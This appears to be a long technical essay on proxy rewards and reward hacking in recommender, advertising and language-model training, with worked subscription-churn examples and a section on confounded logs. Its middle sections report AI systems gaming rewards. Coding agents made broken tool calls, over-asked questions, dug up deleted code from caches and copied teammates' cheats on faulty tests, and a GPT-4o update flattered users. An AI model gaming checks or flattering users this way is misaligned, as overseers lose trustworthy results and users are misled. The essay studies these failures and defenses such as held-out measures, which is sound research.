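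*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Google looked for behaviours that predict how often people visit a recommendation platform five months later. They began with 2 million people who visited rarely, of whom about 2.3% had become frequent visitors by the end of the period. They used a model to identify these people from their first four weeks of behaviour. Given one person who would become a frequent visitor and one who wouldn't, the model ranked them correctly 69% of the time. Among people with similar initial activity, this fell to between 57% and 63%.

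Two of the strongest predictors were how soon people returned to the homepage and how varied their topics were. The trend in variety depends on how it is measured. As people visited more often, the *entropy* of their topics rose, meaning they spread their attention over more subjects, but the number of different topics per item viewed fell. A team that measured variety by topics per item would have rewarded the opposite trend.

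Wang and colleagues suggest that a behaviour is more likely to be a cause if it predicts well in many different samples of users. This is weak evidence, since enthusiasm for the platform would produce the same pattern in every sample. Their live tests are more convincing. In one, the reward for a recommendation was multiplied by

exp(5 × change in entropy)

so an item that raised entropy by 0.1 earned 65% more. A measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting both rose, and the gains grew during the test. In the other, an item earned 11 times its usual reward if the user soon returned to the homepage and found something else worth their time. Visits rose, mainly among people who had visited rarely. The homepage test thus measured the step from the new reward to more frequent visits, while the entropy test relied on a proxy for that step. Wang and colleagues report no revenue for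 either.

Spotify went further towards a business outcome. Its existing system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, replaced this with

score = (chance of trying the show) × (1 + expected number of later days on which the user returns to it)

where the later days fall within about two months. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected return scores 0.2. A show with a 6% chance and five expected returns scores 0.36, so the system recommends it instead.

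To predict how often listeners would return to a show, Spotify used data from everyone who had discovered the show anywhere in the app. This supplies far more data than recommendations alone, but it requires a surrogacy assumption that someone who discovers a show through a recommendation returns to it as often as a similar person who searched for it. In the live test, the predictions matched later listening almost perfectly, even though one might expect people who searched for a show to be more interested in it.

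In that test, each user received one recommendation on the home screen, and Spotify tracked their listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, all the policies tested chose the same show. The other 63% spent 81% more time on the recommended show under the new policy than under the old one, although fewer of them tried it.

The 81% refers to a single show per user, so it is weak evidence of a change in total listening. A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. In week eight, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than under the old ranking. This figure is better for estimating business value because it subtracts any listening that the new shows took from other podcasts. The effect took weeks to build up, so an early measurement would have understated it. Maystre and colleagues measured podcast listening in both tests, and listeners may have played less music. It is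 also an assumption that more podcast listening leads people to keep their subscriptions or brings in more advertising.

The social media company ShareChat used past experiments to build its signal. Its video recommender predicts nine behaviours, such as liking and sharing, and ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predictions. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues learned the weights from their effect on a long-run metric. They randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks, estimated how users would respond to other weights, and chose those with the best lower confidence bound.

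Even with this much data, retention was too noisy to use as the reward. The confidence interval for the improvement extended to 300%, more than any change in recommendations could plausibly achieve. Jeunen and colleagues instead used a *learnt reward*, a metric fitted to past randomised experiments so that it detects changes in the long-run metric as reliably as possible. Because those experiments measured the effects of actual changes, using the learnt reward is less likely to repeat the mistake with the app reminders, as long as new changes resemble the old ones.

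Two 14-day tests compared the learnt weights with the existing ones. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change:

| Metric | First platform, 6.4 million users | Second platform, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, but retention may not have changed on the first. Retention here is the share of users who open the app the next day, so it is itself an early signal of whether they will still be using it next year. Jeunen and colleagues say the method brings significant value to the business, but they report engagement and not revenue.

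### Conversions, clicks and what an advertiser earns

Advertising signals are closer to money, since advertisers pay for clicks and purchases. In the auctions that Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied at Meta, the existing system showed the ad with the highest value of

bid × expected conversion rate

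where a conversion is whatever the advertiser wants from the user, such as a purchase or a subscription. Xu and colleagues added an estimate of the conversions that would follow over about two weeks if the user saw the ad. To keep the system close to the existing auction, they limited this estimate to at most 8% of an ad's score.

Xu and colleagues tested the new score for six weeks, with 40 million users in each group. Conversions rose by 4% to 10%, while the number of ads shown stayed almost the same. They treat conversions as a proxy for long-run engagement, and count each one equally, whether the user buys a car or a phone case.

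They don't report Meta's revenue, which could have moved either way. Whenever the new score changes which ad wins, the new winner has a lower bid × expected conversion rate than the ad it replaces, so Meta may lose some revenue immediately. It could recover this if advertisers who get more conversions raise their bids. The test would have trouble detecting this recovery, because it randomised users and the same advertisers were presumably bidding in both groups.

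*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train AdLlama, a language model for its text-writing tool. The researchers started with past ads that had several versions of the text but the same image, title and targeting. For each pair of versions, they recorded which had the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). They trained a reward model to predict the winner, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length.

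In a ten-week test, 34,849 American advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained to imitate well-written ads. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13% for that increase, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked what it wrote.

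Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. However, they measured clicks, which they acknowledge are a proxy for purchases, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Their conclusion about returns depends on the extra visitors buying nearly as often as the others. If livelier text attracts people who are merely curious, a smaller share of clicks will lead to a purchase. A fall of about 6% in that share would cancel out the whole gain, and an advertiser who pays per click would then pay more for the same sales.

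### Coding activity and finished software

A signal can stop tracking the outcome when people change how they work. Suppose a software firm's programmers start using AI, and their coding activity triples while the number of releases rises by only a fifth.

Before AI, a manager might reasonably have used coding activity as a surrogate for releases. In this example, activity triples with AI, so the old ratio would predict three times as many releases, but there are only 1.2 times as many. The surrogate fails because the same amount of activity leads to fewer releases when AI produces it. A firm that wants to reward a coding agent for activity should first measure how much of the agent's own work reaches a release, and whether anyone uses the result.

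## Checking how the reward behaves when a policy is trained against it

Coding activity stopped predicting releases once programmers changed how they worked. Training a policy on a proxy reward also changes behaviour, always towards whatever scores highest. A proxy can therefore track value closely under the current policy but fail under a policy trained on it, because training moves behaviour to where the proxy and value diverge.

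### Three behaviours, one of them new

Suppose the subscription service wants to reduce churn, so it gives its agent one point for every month that a subscriber stays. Suppose also that the agent can apply an $18 credit to a subscriber's account, as support staff occasionally do. In a month with a credit, the subscriber yields only $2 but has just a 0.5% chance of leaving. Call the policy of applying it every month *Credit*. With points and cash both discounted at 0.99 a month, the three policies compare as follows:

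| Policy | Points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 20.2 | $504.0 |
| Hold | 33.6 | $671.1 |
| Credit | 66.9 | $133.8 |

Points correctly rank Hold above Send. Training then produces Credit, which scores the most points but is worth the least. Muslimani and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare a reward's ranking with an expert's. The coefficient is 1 for Hold and Send alone and −0.33 when Credit is included, so a team should recompute it with runs from the trained policy.

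More data from the incumbent wouldn't have revealed much. If staff sent no offers and applied credits at random in 1% of months, the correlation between points and cash would be 0.994 over all recorded months, including those after a subscriber has left. A reward model that predicted $20 for every subscribed month would be wrong by only 18 cents a month on average. But a policy trained on that prediction would choose Credit, which is worth $537.3 less than Hold.

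### When a proxy can't be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, training that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true rewards for cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 2, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards are unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, they become hackable, because the proxy gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth only 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

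Even the first version is hackable once random policies are allowed. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in ten scores 1.1 on the proxy and 1.15 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores only 1 on the proxy but 2 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stationary policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't remove the problem.

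The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it counts a reward as hackable if there is any reversal, however small, even one involving low-scoring, high-value behaviours that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. In an experimental study that they cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. For a firm, the theorem mostly means that it can't expect to certify a simplified reward in advance, so it has to limit which policies training can reach or how hard training optimises.

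### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who were too expensive. They used it to label the preferred text in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how its gold score changed as optimisation proceeded.

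They measured distance from the initial policy by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two policies give every output the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

"Best of n" means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its data. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Under the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results with n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

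Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. The policy with the highest proxy score tends to have a lower true reward than its score, as in the optimizer's curse, but true reward doesn't fall as the proxy score rises. It falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as training changes the policy.

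*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric account of how training a policy on a proxy reward can reduce the true reward. One can represent a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. At first, moving in the direction that increases the proxy fastest may increase both rewards. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may increase the proxy while reducing the true reward. The paper derives a rule for stopping before that happens.

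More preference data allows more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. If K is much smaller than log M, the firm is wasting data, and if it is much larger, the policy may be exploiting errors. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 40%.

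The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, and the experiments again used a large model in place of people. The experiments also reweighted or selected from a fixed model's answers instead of training a new policy. √log M fit the data only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 and 0.990 in the main test), but both fit far better than √M (0.803). So the exact formula is uncertain, but the slow growth seems well supported.

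Selecting among a policy's answers can cause reward hacking even without further training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that using an imperfect reward model to pick the best of N answers leads to reward hacking when N is large. A firm that samples more answers to each question and picks the highest-scoring one is therefore optimising against the reward model, even if it never retrains its policy.

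### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it fits the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by defining a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

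In one simulation, self-driving cars were trained to help regulate motorway traffic. The true goal was short journeys, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway flowing freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain over the base policy:

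true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The χ² term measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each state-action pair. It grows very large if the new policy often does what the base policy rarely did.

If the base policy is the service with 1% credits, switching to Credit raises the proxy by 0.70 standard deviations. But χ² is 132, so the penalty is 1.27 even though r is 0.994. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the service won't lose more than $536 per subscriber, and the actual loss is $535. If the trainer subtracted the penalty from the proxy, any increase in credits would lower the score, and training would stay at the base policy.

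The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. If staff had never applied a credit, points and cash would have a correlation of 1 and the penalty in the formula would be zero, but the guarantee would not cover a new policy that applies credits.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulations. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better and the units differ between rows:

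| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

In traffic control and insulin dosing, the penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, presumably because the best restrictions were very different from the base policy's. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward on each task. A firm choosing the strength this way needs some measure of true value, even if it can't train on that measure.

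The choice of which distance to limit also matters. The usual penalty for language models compares action probabilities. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin at every step, which hardly changes those probabilities but over time pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the *states* the policy reaches prevents this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that works over many steps.

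Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. These policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Neither method can guarantee anything about behaviour that the base policy never shows, because the true reward for that behaviour could be arbitrarily bad.

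### Accurate reward models and poor policies

In the subscription example, the reward's average error was 18 cents, but the loss was $537.3 because the average covered only months under the incumbent policy, and the new policy led to situations outside them. Learned reward models have the same weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a reward model that is accurate on the base policy's outputs counts as a correlated proxy but can still be hacked under optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that an estimated reward can converge to the truth while the policy trained on it fails. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from the estimated reward prevents this failure if the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

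A reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of how well training against it will go. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. But high-scoring reward models often failed to help when they were trained from a different starting model than the policy.

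In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which reward errors affect training. Scoring a bad answer too low does no harm, and scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because policy-gradient training can otherwise stall on mediocre answers that the model already gives often.

An error on an answer that the initial policy almost never gives also has a negligible effect, but only for a while. The theorem behind this result covers a simplified class of policies, and for it to apply, the answer's initial probability has to be exponentially smaller the longer training continues. An error that is harmless at first may therefore start to matter later, which is a reason to repeat the check during training.

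### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated coding environments, but it also trains Composer models on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor puts a version of the model into its product, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. The main advantage is that Cursor doesn't have to simulate users, who are harder to simulate than computers.

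Training soon exposed two faults in the reward. One was in the data pipeline, which discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the update reduced the probability of failed attempts but never that of broken calls. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a broken call, which effectively earns 0, is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and giving broken calls a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem, but a rising share of discarded examples, especially on hard tasks, would have been a clear sign.

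The other fault was that part of the reward was based on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of writing risky code. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage asking too many. Cursor noticed the problem when monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of responses that contained edits. It changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate but did not publish the details.

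A small calculation shows why the incentive never reversed. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good edit, −2 for a bad one and 0 for a question. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking only if the edit has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3 for the user's time, the threshold falls to 57%. With a penalty of this kind, asking is still the better choice when a request is really unclear.

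Cursor compared an improved Composer 1.5 with the previous version in live A/B tests:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also don't list the reward's components, so these measures may overlap with what the model trained on. The clarifying-question hack could also raise the first measure. Suppose 60 of 100 requests lead to safe edits that persist 90% of the time, and 40 lead to risky edits that persist half the time. Overall, 74% of edits persist. If the model replaces half of the risky edits with questions, the rate rises to 80%, but the number of lasting edits falls from 74 to 64.

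### Whether real users keep a model honest

Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes reward hacking more of a risk but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will complain when the model cheats, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

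That last step assumes the point in dispute. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so their displeasure never affected the reward. Monitoring caught the excess of questions, and it works in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools, with no users involved.

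User ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

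Before release, the offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. It has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

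OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. But the case is strong evidence against relying on users' immediate reactions as a safeguard. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which largely overlapped with what the new reward already measured. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found a more serious version of this problem in experiments, where models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users in ways that standard tests may miss.

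Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that users notice quickly and that affect the reward. A programmer soon discovers that code doesn't run, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, and Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour.

### Hacks that spread without training

A model can pass every check during training and still learn a reward hack after deployment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

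The models' weights were fixed throughout, so the cheating spread through what the agents read. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for another, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

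Agents still copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Early warnings from honest agents helped a great deal. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Deleting rejected cheats from shared records is probably safer than only labelling them. A firm that trains on its agents' accepted work should check that work first, because one faulty test could let through a cheat that the next model then learns.

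### Watching for the point where the curves part

The most useful precaution is to keep one measure of value out of the reward and estimate it at every checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple warning sign, a proxy reward that rises from one checkpoint to the next while independently assessed performance falls. It recommends reporting both measures rather than the gap between them, because the size of the gap depends on the proxy's units.

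Suppose the subscription service trains its agent on points, starting from a policy that sends offers half the time:

| Checkpoint | Months with an offer | Months with a credit | Points | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 25.2 | $566.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 29.6 | $622.0 |
| 3 | 5% | 1% | 32.6 | $655.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 35.3 | $642.8 |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 44.7 | $491.6 |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 66.9 | $133.8 |

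Both columns rise early in training because the agent is learning to stop sending offers. They diverge after checkpoint 3, so the service should stop training and keep the version from checkpoint 3.

In practice the value column is an estimate. One subscriber's return varies by about $450, so detecting the $12.2 fall from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4 at two standard errors takes about 11,000 simulated subscribers per checkpoint. Detecting the larger fall to checkpoint 5 takes only about 50. A team that can run only a few simulations will therefore notice serious reward hacking but may stop training a little late.

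Reading the highest-scoring runs takes less work and is often quicker. At checkpoint 4, the subscribers who stay longest get a credit about every ten months, which anyone who knows the business would question. Reading also catches hacks that don't show up in the curves. An exploit may be present from the first checkpoint, or it may raise the proxy without lowering value, in which case the value curve never turns down.

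Limiting the distance from a trusted policy gives the team more time to notice a problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty on this distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't raise its peak, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. A team that uses a penalty therefore still needs the held-back measure, including to decide how strong the penalty should be.

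The held-back measure loses its independence if the team uses it too often to select policies. Choosing among six checkpoints does little damage, but choosing among hundreds of training runs by the same noisy estimate brings back the optimizer's curse. In that case, the team should confirm the result on fresh data, ideally with a different measure.

Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward. Checkpoint 3 is still worth $16.1 less than Hold, and a longer run would go wrong in the same way. The lasting fix is to include the missing cost in the reward, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. If the service replaces points with net cash, Credit scores $133.8 and further training leads to Hold.

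## Checking that the agent observes enough to choose well

With net cash as the reward, the subscription service's agent learns Hold. That is the right policy if every subscriber reacts to offers the same way, but some subscribers probably mind offers more than others do. A variant of the example shows how much the service loses if its agent can't tell the two kinds of subscriber apart.

### The price of a missing feature

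Suppose half of the subscribers are *tolerant* and leave at 2% a month whether or not they get an offer. The other half are *touchy* and leave at 6% in a month with an offer and 2% in a month without one. Churn after a first offer still averages 4%, and the two halves have identical records until the service sends an offer.

| Policy | Value of a tolerant subscriber | Value of a touchy subscriber | Average |
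|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | $671.1 | $671.1 | $671.1 |
| Send to everyone | $838.9 | $360.2 | $599.6 |
| Send to the tolerant half only | $838.9 | $671.1 | $755.0 |

An agent that can't distinguish the halves does best with Hold. A feature that identified the tolerant half would raise the average from $671.1 to $755.0, so collecting it is worth at most $83.9 per subscriber. Sending to everyone is less harmful than in the original example, where it was worth $504.0, because touchy subscribers tend to leave early and a growing share of those who remain are tolerant.

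An imperfect feature is worth less. Sending to a subscriber every month beats holding only if the chance that they are tolerant exceeds

(671.1 − 360.2) / (838.9 − 360.2) = 65%

A feature that classifies subscribers correctly 80% of the time is worth $36.0 per subscriber, but one that is correct 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would choose to hold regardless of what the feature showed.

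### Histories and beliefs

Like a state, a record has the *Markov property* if everything earlier adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next:

P(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, a_t, everything earlier) = P(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, a_t)

Shi, Wan and colleagues show in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) that when the Markov property holds, some policy that uses only the current record does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. When the property fails, a policy that also uses earlier records may do better.

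The service's billing record doesn't have the property once offers go out, because a subscriber who stays after an offer is slightly more likely to be tolerant. If b is the probability that a subscriber is tolerant, then after they receive an offer and stay,

new b = 0.98 b / [0.98 b + 0.94 (1 − b)]

b starts at 50%, rises to 51% after one offer and passes 65% after fifteen. A new subscriber and one who has stayed through fifteen offers may have the same bill this month, but the best policy is to hold for the new subscriber and keep sending offers to the other.

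The probability b is a simple *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. Rawat explains that a partially observable problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if you treat the belief as the state. Because beliefs vary continuously, exact planning is usually intractable, so designers more often give the policy the history or a summary of it. Here, the number of past offers is a sufficient summary.

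Memory helps only if the history contains evidence, and gathering that evidence can cost too much. The only way to learn a new subscriber's type is to send offers and see whether they stay. Doing this from the start earns about $72 less than Hold, so Hold remains the best policy even for an agent with perfect memory. A "not interested" button could change that by revealing the type without driving the subscriber away.

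### How badly a policy without memory can do

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In their example, the two states look the same to the agent. In one, action A earns R and moves to the other state, while action B loses R and stays put. In the other, B earns R and moves back, while A loses R and stays put. With R = $1 and γ = 0.99, the possible policies compare as follows:

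| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always picks the winning action | $100 |
| Always picks the same action, in the best case | −$98 |
| Picks A or B at random | $0 |
| Alternates between A and B, in the worst case | $98 |

The gap between the first two policies is 2γR/(1−γ), which grows without limit as R grows. Randomising avoids the worst outcome, so Singh and colleagues recommend including random policies in the search. But an agent that remembers only its previous action recovers almost all of the loss.

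Hidden state can also cause errors in algorithms that update the value of one observation using the estimated value of the next. Singh and colleagues describe two observations that both lead, with no immediate reward, to the same third observation. One route then reliably gives a reward of 2 and the other doesn't. One-step methods give both starting points the same value because they update both from the shared observation's single estimated value. Averaging the returns of complete runs gives the right values.

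Losses are typically smaller than in these examples. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory often perform fairly well in practice, although finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. The two-state example is extreme because the two states require opposite actions and the mistake repeats forever. The subscription service loses 11% of the achievable value by not knowing the type.

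### Logs that omit the reasons for an action

Missing information does more damage when the people who made the logged decisions had it. Suppose the service's staff could recognise tolerant subscribers from unrecorded phone conversations and sent monthly offers only to them. The logs would show 2% churn after an offer and 2% without one. Training on those logs would give Send an estimated value of 25/0.0298 = $838.9. Sending to everyone actually yields only $599.6, which is less than the $755.0 from the staff's policy that it would replace.

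The subscriber's type is a *confounder*, an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and what follows it. In the logs, P(leave | offer) is 2%. If the service sends a first offer to anyone regardless of type, the probability of leaving, written P(leave | do(offer)), is 4%. Rawat distinguishes this from ordinary partial observability, where an agent can plan around what it doesn't know. Confounding biases standard estimates with no sign that they are wrong.

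Such logs are common. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that firms often target customers by rules of thumb, and that even automated systems use unlogged features.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. A second service where offers harm nobody, but staff still send them to only half of the subscribers, would produce logs that look exactly like the first service's, with 2% churn everywhere, so no algorithm could distinguish the two from their logs. The logs contain no information about how the other half would react to an offer. Send is worth $432.0 on average if they would all leave after the first offer, and $1,669.5 if offers would stop them from ever leaving. Hold's $671.1 lies between these values, so the logs can't show which policy is better. Kallus and Zhou (2020) prove in *Confounding-Robust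 Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that collecting more confounded data makes the estimated bounds converge to the true bounds, which remain apart.

Rawat simulates a less extreme case, in which a retailer moves customers through a five-stage sales funnel and decides each period whether to offer a promotion. Promotions are more likely when consumer sentiment is good, but the logs don't record sentiment. Good sentiment tends to coincide with good market conditions, in which customers advance more easily anyway. At the strongest level of confounding, Rawat's settings imply that a promotion appears to move a customer forward 68% of the time, when the true rate is 61.5%. The error in the estimated policy value grows steadily with the strength of the confounding.

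The simulation also tested four corrections, each of which uses a different kind of extra data:

| Extra data | Result |
|---|---|
| Market conditions | Removed the bias |
| Whether a marketing follow-up took place, the only route by which promotions had an effect | Removed the bias |
| Random cost shocks that changed how often the retailer ran promotions | Low bias, but noisy estimates |
| Two imperfect measures of sentiment | Low bias, moderate noise |

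Rawat built the simulation so that the assumptions behind all four methods hold. The results show that the corrections work when a retailer has the right data, but a real retailer would have to argue that its data meet those assumptions. The second correction, for example, fails if a promotion also affects customers who receive no follow-up.

### Randomising, recording and bounding

The most reliable remedy is to randomise some actions. Sending one offer to each of 2,000 randomly chosen subscribers is enough to reveal the extra churn within a month. This costs about $16,600 in lost value (2,000 × $8.29), whereas switching 100,000 subscribers to Send by mistake would cost about $7.2 million compared with Hold.

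A plain trial measures only the average effect and would lead the service to choose Hold. To earn the full $755.0, the service should also ask staff, before the lottery, which subscribers they would have chosen. It would then find churn of 2% among the staff's choices and 6% among the others. The staff's judgements supply the missing feature, as long as staff keep recording them.

Recording the reasons can also correct future logs without a formal trial. If z is the recorded reason, the service can estimate

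P(leave | do(offer)) = Σ_z P(leave | offer, z) × P(z)

which averages over the types in the whole population instead of only those who received offers. But this requires some offers to every type. If staff never send offers to touchy subscribers, the service still has no estimate of P(leave | offer, touchy). The records would at least expose the gap, and a policy could safely imitate the staff.

If the service can do neither, it can calculate how wrong its estimate might be. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) explains that bounds are typically useless unless one limits the influence of the hidden variable. A common limit, which Kallus and Zhou also use, is a number Γ of at least 1 such that

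1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given everything staff knew) / (odds given the records) ≤ Γ

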